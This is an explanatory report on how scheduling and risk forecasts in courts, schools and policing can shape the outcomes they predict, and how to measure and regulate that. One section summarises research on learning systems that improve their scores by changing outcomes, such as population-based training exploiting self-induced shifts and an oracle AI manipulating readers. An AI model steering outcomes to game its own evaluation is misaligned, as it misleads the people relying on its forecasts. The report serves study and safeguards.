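Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has had no effect on the outcome it forecasts. Suppose the software correctly forecasts that 50% of damp cases finish in full slots, and 50% still finish after the court shortens the slots. Then the shorter slots have not changed how many cases finish. In general, for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment did not affect the outcome.

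They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. That conclusion makes sense for a hospital that wants to improve survival, but a court often wants to save time without changing results. If 50% of damp cases still finish in half the time, the software has saved the court 50 hours a month. A scheduler that shortens hearings should therefore stay calibrated, and a loss of calibration is a reason to investigate.

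The proof also assumes that there are only two groups and that their forecasts differ. With more groups, harm to one can offset benefit to another that has the same forecast. Suppose the software gives a 50% forecast to both damp cases and deposit disputes. After the court changes its slots, 40% of the damp cases and 60% of the deposit disputes finish. If the groups are equally large, half of the cases with a 50% forecast finish, so the software passes the calibration check. The court would have to check calibration separately for each type of case to detect the harm to damp cases.

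Engineers who find poor calibration usually retrain the model. In the first court, the retrained model is calibrated: it forecasts 30% for damp cases, and 30% of them finish. Its AUC is 0.70, and its average squared error has fallen from 0.23 to 0.21. On all three measures it is at least as good as the original model was before deployment. Retraining has removed the poor calibration, which was the only sign of harm, but the short slots remain, so the forecast is now at a stable point.

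### What the retrained model learns

The new forecast of 30% can also hide later improvements. Suppose a new rule makes landlords disclose repair records early, which raises the chance of finishing a damp case by 15 percentage points in any slot. In full slots, 65% of damp cases would now finish, enough to qualify them for full slots under the court's scheduling rule. But the court sees results only from short slots, where the completion rate rises from 30% to 45%, so it keeps giving damp cases short slots.

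*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes the same problem in medicine. In its example, a hospital denies a form of life support to patients whom a model gives less than a 10% chance of survival. The technology may later improve enough to save some such patients, but nobody would notice because none of them receive it.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that a prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If a hopeless claim fails after a ten-minute hearing, the short hearing did no harm. But the tribunal does not learn whether a longer hearing would have made a difference, and no one can tell from its records whether this claim was hopeless or needed more time.

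In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed what happens when people act on a risk score to prevent the outcome it predicts, and engineers then replace it with a score fitted to the results. In one example, a score correctly identifies a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission to hospital. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need admission. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes then underestimates the drug's danger. Similarly, a court that phones parties whose interpreter is unconfirmed could end up with a model that assigns no added risk to an unconfirmed interpreter.

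Unlike the loop in the housing court, this one is self-defeating, and the new score may lead people to withdraw the help that was working. Later versions of the score either settle or keep swinging between two values, like the self-defeating delay forecasts in the earlier example. Even if the score settles, it does not generally lead to the fewest bad outcomes that the available help could achieve.

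Liley and colleagues also found that a better fitting method can produce worse measured performance, because engineers test each version of a model on data that the previous version has altered. Managers might then reject an update that was a real improvement.

One remedy they discuss is to keep using the old score alongside the new one. The court would still phone the parties the first model flagged, and use the second model to find cases that still needed help after the call. Another is to leave a random group of cases unscored and fit the model only to those, though that group would lose any benefit the score brings.

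*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. If the housing court has equal numbers of old and new damp cases, refitting the model with equal weight on every case gives a forecast of 40%. Giving the new cases half as much weight raises it to 43%. This slows the drift, but the old records become less relevant every year, and once software schedules every hearing, no new cases will be free of its influence.

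### Finding problems only where somebody looks

In the housing court, the software at least receives a result for every case. A stronger feedback loop can develop when an organisation records events only where it sends staff.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

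If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and 11% in the other, the share of patrols going to the second eventually approaches 100%. If the chances are equal, the long-run split depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so patrols may not settle at an equal split even though the neighbourhoods are the same. In both cases the allocation continues to match the records, because most recorded crimes come from the neighbourhood with more patrols.

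Crime reports from residents weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues ran the model on two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. Patrols assigned in proportion to those estimates would have spent 56.7% of their time in the first area, but the model sent them there all the time. If residents' reports have the same weight as crimes police discover, the researchers' formula sends patrols to the first area about 60% of the time. That figure assumes residents report crime equally well everywhere, which the researchers doubt.

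One proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that police discover, with a larger share discarded in the places they visit most. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. Two areas with equal crime then contribute equally to the record. In simulations, this brought the allocation of police back in line with the true crime rates.

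Ordinary hearing records resemble residents' reports more than police discoveries, because courts log a result for every hearing, whatever the software predicted. The full runaway loop would need a task where staff find problems only in the files they open. The government is funding case coordinators for every Crown Court, and they might have such a task. If software sent them to the types of case in which they had already found the most problems, a type with slightly fewer problems could eventually get no checks. Nobody has announced a plan to direct coordinators this way.

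### Does the best score go to the most accurate forecast?

So far, nobody has intended the harm, and no software has tried to improve its score by changing the outcome. But changing the outcome can improve the score. In the earlier example of trials with and without a confirmed witness, exaggerated forecasts scored better than accurate ones.

Statisticians normally discourage dishonest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Average squared error works this way if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that this guarantee fails when the forecast can affect the outcome. For any strictly proper rule, the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate in some situations even though exactly one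 accurate forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, it is almost never accurate.

In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the assumed formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same average squared error, 0.09, so the score doesn't favor the one under which the bank probably survives. Announcing that a run is certain would be inaccurate but would score better than either, because the chance of a run would become 94.6% and the average squared error would fall to 0.054.

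The same incentive could arise with software that forecasts whether a trial will collapse. If lawyers stopped preparing for trials that the software rated as likely to collapse, those trials would become more likely to collapse, and a forecast of certain collapse might get the best score.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that if there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, but that no rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Such a rule could therefore be used for a forecast of whether a trial will start on its listed day, but not for one that separates effective, cracked and ineffective trials, as the Crown Court's statistics do. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that ordinary proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation,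 and constructed a simple class of rules for two outcomes that deter it.

### Which training methods find the incentive

An incentive affects software only if the training method can respond to it. Ordinary retraining can't, because it compares models only on existing records. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that repeated retraining leads to forecasts that come true or nearly do, rather than the exaggerated forecasts that score best. In the bank example, a first forecast below 60% would drift towards 10%, and one above 60% would drift towards 90%.

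In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which methods exploit such an incentive. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The program can therefore make its later task easier by making a larger error now.

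With ordinary training, programs almost never learned to make the bad prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many versions of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make it, even though the error measure had not changed. A version that happened to make its own task easier scored well, so the selection process copied it.

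Selection between versions was not the only cause. In a second test, a program that learned by trial and error was meant to maximize only its immediate reward, but in three of five runs it mostly chose the action that brought reward later.

To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved the versions between copies of the environment, so that a version that made its task easier would leave the benefit to the next one. This largely worked in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training also made users' interests change faster and further.

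Moving versions around would probably help even less in a court, because a forecast can change the hearing it describes, before any later round. Suppose a supplier tries two versions of a hearing-length model. One estimates how long each hearing needs and is wrong by 15 minutes on average. The other forecasts 30 minutes for every hearing, and judges who see the next parties waiting usually finish within five minutes of that. The second version has the smaller error in every court. A supplier that kept the version with the smallest error in live use would choose the second without knowing why its error was so small.

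### Learning from forecasts that nobody read

One way to remove the incentive is to score only forecasts that cannot influence anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They worried that a very capable oracle might choose answers that manipulated its readers. In their design, the system occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic process later compares it with what happened. The oracle gets a reward only for these hidden answers, so it has nothing to gain by influencing a reader.

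One experiment tested the idea on 26 invented companies. When the forecast is hidden, each company earns a fixed profit. When investors see it, the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the published forecast is 6, it earns 7.8. To be accurate once published, the forecast for that company would have to be 10.5. The program learned to predict the profits companies earn when the forecast is hidden almost perfectly, but its published forecasts stayed too low.

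A court could prefer that kind of error. To find out how much time a damp dispute needs, it should ask how long the hearing would last without a forecast. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the design amounts to a familiar technique, in which a model keeps learning from a random selection of new cases. A court could therefore use it with an ordinary statistical model.

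A hearing needs a slot even when nobody has seen its forecast. If the listing officer gives every such hearing the usual half-hour, the model will learn how long hearings last when judges have half an hour. To avoid this, the court would have to give these hearings generous slots, which takes up judge time. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, so court staff should not use another forecasting tool to schedule these hearings.

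### Forecasts for each possible slot

A forecast can instead give a separate figure for each available action. For damp cases, the software would forecast that 50% will finish if given a full slot and 30% if given a short one. The court's choice of slot does not make either figure wrong.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) identifies conditions under which conditional forecasting works. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, a correct conditional forecast always exists and remains correct after it is published.

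Either condition could fail in a court. If a lawyer sees the forecast and drops a witness before the listing officer has chosen a slot, the forecast has affected the hearing through the lawyer's decision rather than the choice of slot. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar limit in lending. A bank can allow for the effect of interest rates by forecasting defaults at each rate, but it is harder to allow for customers who change their finances to suit the model.

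The second condition fails if listing officers give full slots to the most complicated damp cases. The records might then show that 40% of cases given full slots finished, compared with 45% of those given short slots, even if every case would be more likely to finish with more time. The housing court also needs recent examples of both kinds of slot, but it has had no full ones since it shortened every damp hearing.

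Even if both conditions hold, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false forecast, because the court sees results only for the slot length it chooses. In full slots, 50% of damp cases finish, so the best possible average squared error is 0.25. In short slots, 30% finish, and the best possible error is 0.21. To get the lower error, a forecaster could falsely tell the court that full slots make no difference. The court would then choose short slots and never see the full-slot results needed to test that claim.

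Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. The court could tie the forecaster's score to the court's own goal, such as the number of cases finished, so that a false claim that led to a worse decision would also lower that score. Or it could score only the estimated gap between the forecast and the true rate, so that the forecaster would gain no advantage from an outcome that is naturally easier to predict.

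### What today's schedulers could do

A model can drift into a loop if its forecasts affect hearings and engineers refit it to the results. Exploiting an incentive takes much more, because the model must also come from a process that rewards good scores in live use and can try different ways of getting them.

There is no public evidence that any court scheduler has learned to manipulate hearings to improve its score. Drift is the more realistic risk if courts use and refit the published models described so far, because those models fit forecasts to past records. The English courts service does not appear to have said how J-AI's developers train or update the tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether even drift is possible there.

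People could still provide some of the missing selection. If a court service tried several products and kept the one with the smallest error in live use, it would be doing once, by hand, what population-based training does repeatedly. Choosing once among three or four products is weak selection, but it could still favour the one that always forecasts half an hour. The J-AI pilot's criteria include listing accuracy, so comparing later versions of the tool in a similar way would carry this risk unless the evaluators also counted how many cases had to come back.

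## How can a forecast's effect on its outcome be measured?

In the housing court, 30% of damp cases finish in half-hour slots, but researchers cannot tell from the court's records alone how many would have finished if nobody had seen the forecast. To measure the forecast's effect, they need similar cases that it did not influence. The most reliable way to get them is to choose at random which cases the forecast is used for. If a court will not do that, researchers can compare cases on either side of a cut-off, or from before and after the forecast was introduced, but the results are less certain.

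### Running the software in silence

Before launch, a court can have the software forecast every case without showing the results to anyone who schedules or hears cases. This silent running measures how accurate the forecasts are when they cannot influence the outcomes. It also gives the court's normal adjournment rate, which researchers need to plan a larger test.

Silent running cannot measure the forecast's effect, because nobody acts on the forecast. It can also make the software look better than it is. If listing officers already give damp disputes half-hour slots, a forecast of half an hour will seem accurate.

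### Hiding the forecast in some cases

After launch, the court can keep hiding the forecast in a randomly chosen set of cases, called a holdout. Suppose the software forecasts 30 minutes for each of several hundred damp disputes. The hearings last 32 minutes on average when staff see the forecast, and 50 minutes when they don't and the listing officer relies on the lawyers' estimate. Because the holdout was chosen at random, the difference shows that seeing the forecast shortened the hearings by about 18 minutes. Showing the forecast to staff also made it look much more accurate, as one would expect of a self-fulfilling forecast.

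*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment like this on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. Staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and nobody else knew which came next, so prosecutors could not time a case to get the scores.

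In the first 1,891 cases, judges released about 75% of defendants without requiring cash, whether or not they had the scores. Of the defendants whose judge had the scores, 29.7% later missed a court date, compared with 29.3% of the others. With so few cases, that difference has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the trial could have failed to detect an effect as large as that of the Californian text reminders.

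In Utah, the same scores did change decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files. Judges released about 24% of defendants without cash bail when they had the scores and about 18% when they did not. The share of defendants arrested or cited for a new offence within two years works out at about 17% with the scores and 16% without them, a gap that could easily be chance. Both trials follow a forecast through to a decision and an outcome, but the decisions were about bail, not listing, and neither trial covers retraining.

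An average effect can conceal opposite effects on different cases. Imai and colleagues sort defendants by what would happen to them under each possible decision, and hearings can be sorted the same way. Some damp disputes would finish in either a full or a short slot, and some would finish in neither. Others would finish only in a full slot, and a few perhaps only in a short one, because a judge with little time rules at once instead of adjourning for more evidence. If 50% of cases finish in full slots and 30% in short ones, the short slots may have stopped 20% of cases from finishing and helped none. Alternatively, they may have stopped 50% from finishing and helped a different 30% to finish. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from the trial alone, because each case gets only one slot.

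Comparing hearings with and without the forecast can understate its effect. A judge who sees the forecast in half of damp disputes may come to think of them all as thirty-minute cases and hurry the other half too. Hearings then get shorter in both groups, which shrinks the difference between them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases can distort such estimates. Liu and colleagues add that a score may attract more attention when it appears in only some files than when it appears in all of them.

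A court that keeps retraining its model needs a permanent holdout, a set of cases scheduled without the forecast. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose its size. Suppose a court has 10,000 cases a year, and each case in the holdout wastes ten minutes. Each of the other cases wastes an average of 1,000/n minutes, where n is the number of cases in the holdout, because engineers can fit the model better with a larger holdout. A holdout of 100 cases leads to 100,000 wasted minutes, because the model is poor. A holdout of 5,000 leads to 51,000, because half the cases are scheduled without the forecast. The best size in this example is 1,000 cases, which leads to 19,000 wasted minutes.

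### When cases share a queue

Hiding the forecast in individual cases can give a badly wrong estimate of its effect if all the cases compete for the same slots. Suppose a court holds a fixed number of hearings and cases wait an average of 100 days. The listing officer sees forecasts for half the cases, which makes them easier to fit into gaps in the list. Those cases wait 90 days, while the others wait 110 because the gaps have been filled. The forecast therefore appears to save 20 days. But if the court used it for every case, the average wait would still be 100 days, because giving one case an earlier slot means giving another a later one.

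A trial can also underestimate the effect. Suppose the forecasts leave fewer courtrooms empty, and the court gives the extra time to the next case in line, whether or not that case has a forecast. Everyone then waits 90 days instead of 100. The trial would show no difference between the two groups, even though the forecasts shortened the wait for both.

Other services have the same difficulty. A customer who books a flat on a rental website makes it unavailable to the next customer. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) explains that this biases both the estimated effect of a change being tested and the estimate's margin of error. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes a similar problem on the internet, where engineers test a change on part of the traffic and wrongly treat the result as the effect of changing all of it.

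Companies often use switchback experiments, which alternately turn a change on and off for the whole system. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) found that a mathematical model of the queue can make switchbacks more accurate. If a server is never idle while somebody is waiting, the number of people served depends only on how fast the server works and how often the queue is empty, so researchers can measure changes in idle time. With such a model, they can also randomise individual customers and still estimate the effect of a small change on the whole system.

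Courts fit this model poorly. When a trial collapses, the judge may be idle even though hundreds of cases are waiting. A switchback also works only if the effects of one period fade before they can distort the next, but the busy queue in the earlier example took about 38 weeks to settle. A court that switched every month would mostly be measuring the queue left over from earlier months. Switchbacks would be better for measuring effects that appear the same day, such as hearings overrunning.

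### Randomising whole courthouses

If each courthouse has its own queue, researchers can avoid most of this problem by randomising whole courthouses, as the Kenyan judiciary did with its reports on adjournments. The comparison then includes everyone in the queue, whether they gain or lose a slot.

A court service that plans to use the software everywhere can randomize the order in which courthouses get it, then compare those that have started with those still waiting. A national change, such as October's listing rules, affects both groups, so it should not distort the result much. But the comparison ends when the last courthouse joins, which may be too soon to detect slow effects such as lawyers learning to trust the new dates. Lawyers who work in several courthouses can also carry new habits from one to another.

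The main obstacle is the number of courthouses. Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in adjournments from 30% of cases to 27%. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. If they randomise single cases, the number they need in each arm of the trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.03², or about 3,550.

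The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a fall half as large would require about four times as many cases.

Cases in the same courthouse resemble one another, so each adds less information than an independent case would. The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance. If it is 0.02, only 2% of the variation in adjournments comes from differences between courthouses, but a courthouse's adjournment rate still typically differs from the average by about 6.5 percentage points. Researchers must then multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.02, where m is the number of cases per courthouse.

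| Cases per courthouse | Multiplier | Cases per arm | Courthouses per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 7,000 | 141 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 10,600 | 106 |
| 500 | 10.98 | 39,000 | 78 |

If each courthouse contributes 100 cases, the trial needs 212 courthouses. Kenya had only 123 court stations to divide among three groups. Collecting more cases from each courthouse lowers the number required, but this design always needs at least 71 courthouses per arm. Researchers can use fewer if they also compare each courthouse with its own earlier record. With only two courts, as in the J-AI pilot, they would struggle to distinguish the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed there.

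These figures are for the average case. To find out whether damp disputes in particular suffer, researchers would need that many damp disputes.

Adding cases to a trial can reduce its statistical power. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) examines trials in which a limited number of staff help people, such as tuberculosis patients in Kenya who stop taking their medicine. If researchers enrol more people without adding staff, each person waits longer for help and the effect shrinks. In the paper's model, power therefore rises with the number of people at first and then falls. If a court uses forecasts to tell two clerks whom to phone, a trial with too many cases might make the forecasts look useless when the problem is that the court has too few clerks.

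### Pupils on either side of a cut-off

Many forecasts trigger action only when they cross a cut-off, and cases just above and just below it are nearly alike. The best example of a study that compares such cases comes from schools. Since 2012, Wisconsin has used software to forecast how likely pupils in grades 5 to 8 are to finish high school on time. It labels them as high, moderate or low risk by comparing the forecast with a cut-off of 78.5%, allowing a margin of about 3 percentage points for error. A pupil with a forecast of 75.4% therefore gets the high-risk label, while one with 75.6% gets the moderate label. The state advises schools to help high-risk pupils first.

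*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses records of about 215,000 eighth-graders. The software ranked pupils by their risk of not graduating on time fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, as did 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, in which an effect would appear as a jump in outcomes at the cut-off. Among 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated gain from a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the label may have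 been a successful self-defeating forecast or may have had no effect.

The estimate also depends on how wide a band of pupils the researchers include. It rises to 5.7 points for pupils within 0.005 of the cut-off and falls to 2.4 for those within 0.02, both with wide margins of error. The estimates are this imprecise, despite records of 215,000 pupils, because a threshold study uses only the cases near the cut-off. It also measures the effect only for those cases, and a pupil with a 40% chance of graduating might respond differently to the label.

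Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of a warning system in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence than those without it, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. They had also found the system hard to adopt. The trial was too short to track most students to graduation, which was possible with the Wisconsin records.

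Threshold studies fail when people can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on. In Wisconsin, pupils just above and just below the cut-off had similar characteristics, and their scores did not bunch on either side. The Crown Court's five-day rule would be harder to study this way, because lawyers supply the estimates. An unusually high number of six-day estimates would suggest that lawyers were adjusting them to cross the cut-off. The shared queue is also a problem here, since giving a full slot to a case just above the cut-off may take it from a case just below.

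When a court has too few full slots for all the cases with the same forecast, it can improve on a threshold study by assigning the slots among those cases at random. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers have used this approach to evaluate a programme that sent unemployed Americans to compulsory job-search services based on how long they were forecast to be out of work.

### Better forecasts or more help

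In the Wisconsin study, Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether schools needed individual forecasts at all. They fitted one model to everything known about each pupil, including test scores and attendance, and another only to facts about the school and district, such as local incomes. For each model, they looked at the 11% of pupils rated least likely to graduate, which is roughly the share that the state labels high-risk. Of the pupils picked out by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked out by the simpler model.

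The full model was more accurate, but the difference might not matter. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150. If extra help raises each of these pupils' chances of graduating by five percentage points, about 360 more will graduate, whichever model chooses them. This assumes that help works equally well for the pupils each model would choose, and the simpler model would miss struggling pupils in good schools. Still, the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was finding help that works rather than identifying the pupils who need it.

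*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares two ways for an agency to find more of the people in greatest need: improving its forecasts slightly, or checking slightly more people. Checking more people usually helped more, unless the forecasts explained almost none or almost all of the differences between people. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results. Improving the forecasts is still worthwhile if it is cheap enough.

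A court might therefore prevent more adjournments by hiring another case coordinator than by refining the software that selects cases for coordinators to check. The argument applies less to forecasts of hearing length, because the court must set aside time for every case.

### Before and after

The weakest design compares outcomes before and after a court starts using a forecast. Liu and colleagues describe Alex Albright's study of a 2011 Kentucky bail law. The law required judges to give more weight to a risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a financial bond unless the judge gave a reason not to. Such releases rose abruptly when the law took effect. The short-term increase was larger for white defendants than for Black defendants, by 30% among those at low risk and 62% among those at moderate risk.

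A gradual trend is unlikely to explain such a sudden jump. But the law changed both what judges had to do and what they considered, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score.

A before-and-after study of listing software in England would have worse problems, because the Crown Court's listing rules, funding and staffing are all changing at about the same time. Courts may also join a pilot after an unusually bad year, and would then probably improve anyway. Comparing them with courts that did not get the software helps, as it did in Rome, but only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the software.

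### Learning from ordinary records

Suppose each witness adds 20 minutes to a hearing, and each minute in the forecast adds another half-minute because people use the time they expect to have. The software forecasts 20 minutes per witness. A hearing with one witness then lasts 30 minutes, and one with two lasts 60. These records would look the same if each witness took 30 minutes and the forecast had no effect.

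*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that more records of this kind would not help separate a forecast's effect from the effect of the facts behind it, because the same facts always produce the same forecast. It also gives three conditions under which ordinary records are enough, if they include the forecasts.

The first is that the forecasts contain some randomness. If the software randomly adds or subtracts ten minutes, and hearings with one witness last 25 minutes when the forecast is 10 and 35 when it is 30, then each extra minute in the forecast adds half a minute to the hearing. These records can be used to judge a new model only if the old software could have given the same forecasts for the same cases.

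Records can also be enough if the forecasting model is more complicated than the real link between facts and outcomes. Suppose the software forecasts 20, 60 and 120 minutes for one, two and three witnesses, and the hearings last 30, 70 and 120. If every witness adds the same amount of time, only the forecast can explain why the third adds 50 minutes and the second adds 40. The records then fit only one effect, in which each forecast minute adds half a minute to the hearing. But if third witnesses do take longer, perhaps because they contradict the first two, this method would wrongly attribute their extra time to the forecast.

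The last condition is that the forecast comes in categories, such as "short" and "long". Two nearly identical cases can then fall into different categories, as in a threshold study. To apply the result to cases far from the threshold, researchers must assume that the label has the same effect on every kind of case. This assumption fails if a "short" label rushes damp disputes but not rent disputes.

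In simulations based on American census data, Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors found that a little randomness was enough to recover an effect they had built in. When none of the conditions held, adding the old forecasts to the data made predictions under a new model worse. The Wisconsin researchers also tried the method, treating the yearly refitting of the software as a source of randomness. Adding the software's forecasts to their own model raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. That may mean the forecasts had no influence, or that they changed too little from year to year for the method to detect any.

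The method also assumes that one case's forecast does not affect other cases. In a court with a shared queue, a case might be heard sooner only because it took another case's slot, and researchers using the method could wrongly count that as time saved overall.

### What a court has to log

None of these methods works well without good records, and some of the details are impossible to reconstruct later. In Wisconsin, the login data began in 2018, years after the first of the pupils in the study got their labels. The data identified the school district that had logged in, but not the school, and a district could download all its scores in one visit. A court that wants to measure the effect of its forecasts should record at least these things for every case:

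- **The forecast**, with the date and the version of the model. A court that revises its list in stages needs every forecast, not just the last.
- **Who saw it**, and when. A forecast seen only by the listing officer cannot directly influence how a lawyer prepares. If researchers hid it at random, the log should say so.
- **The slot given**, including its length, date and courtroom, and any later changes.
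- **Overrides**, with the reason. An officer who gives a damp dispute an hour against the software's advice may know about an expert witness who is not in the data.
- **The outcome and its reason**. "Finished in 30 minutes" could mean that the parties agreed or that the judge ran out of time, and an adjournment could be the court's fault or a party's.

### Is it fair to randomise?

A court can withhold forecasts at random and still give every defendant a hearing, though people may object that this is justice by lottery. In Dane County, every defendant had a hearing before a judge who had the police account of the arrest and could consider what the lawyers said. Only the printout of scores depended on the case number. Nobody knew beforehand whether defendants were better off with the printout, and Harvard's ethics board approved the trial. A court that launches software everywhere at once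 also exposes people to something untested and makes its effects much harder to measure.

The objection is stronger when the forecast leads to help that is known to work. If a court sends text reminders only to people the software flags, hiding the flag leaves some people without a reminder, and they may be arrested for missing court. The court could instead send everyone a reminder and randomise help whose benefit is less certain, such as an extra phone call.

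The objection to random assignment is strongest when chance determines the length or date of a hearing. Randomly giving some tenants half an hour instead of an hour would be the most direct way to learn what short slots do, but some might lose their homes because a surveyor had no time to testify. Randomly assigning later trial dates could likewise keep some defendants in custody longer. Parties usually cannot choose another court, and in Utah the defendants did not know whether their judge had the scores. Liu and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop an experiment early, which matters more when the people in it have not agreed to take part.

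A court can reduce the risk by lengthening randomly chosen hearings and never shortening any for the experiment. It could give a full hour to a random group of the damp disputes for which the software suggests half an hour. The tenants in that group would lose nothing, but the extra time would have to come from other people in the queue.

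## Who oversees scheduling forecasts, and would the rules catch feedback?

None of the main official AI rules clearly requires a court to run the trials or keep the records that would reveal feedback from its scheduling forecasts. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada have general rules that cover some public bodies, and India's Supreme Court has drafted rules for courts.

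| Rules | Do they cover scheduling? | Do they require checks after launch? | Do they mention feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not for most court forecasts, but for some agency forecasts | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Yes, if the system is high-risk |
| UK algorithm register | Yes, if the tool significantly influences decisions | No, only a published description | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | At federal agencies, if the effects are significant | Yes | No |
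| Canadian directive | At federal departments, if the tool supports a decision about a client | Yes | No |
| Indian draft regulations | Yes, explicitly | Yes, at least once a year | No |

### The European Union's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act (2024) places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. The entry for courts covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts (Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, 2026, *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*). Software that forecasts how long a hearing will last does neither. A tool that predicts whether a claim will fail comes closer to fitting the entry, because it has to relate the facts of the claim to what the law requires.

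Recital 61, part of the explanatory text that guides interpretation of the Act, excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising judgments and communication between staff, but not scheduling. A tenant whose hearing slot was too short for a surveyor's evidence could argue that the schedule did affect justice in that case. Even then, hearing-length software would have to fit the wording of the list entry, because a recital cannot add to the list.

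Article 6(3) exempts a system that fits an entry from most of the duties if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people, such as by predicting someone's behaviour from personal data, cannot use this exemption. A tool that only sorted incoming claims by type might qualify, but probably not if it also predicted whether each claimant would attend. The developer makes the first assessment of whether a system is exempt, so a supplier may be assessing its own scheduling tool.

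Agency schedulers are more likely than court schedulers to count as high-risk, because other entries cover AI that evaluates eligibility for public benefits or helps officials examine asylum applications. A European version of the American disability fast track could fall under the benefits entry.

Article 15 addresses feedback directly by requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after launch to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs. The housing court's records of shortened damp hearings would be an example of such data.

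It is unclear whether a model that engineers refit once a year "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 15. Both articles also focus on what happens to later data, but a forecast can harm someone before any retraining. If the tenant's lawyer drops the surveyor because the slot is short, the harm is the same whether or not engineers ever use the record of that hearing.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as courts and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

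### English judges and the ministry's software

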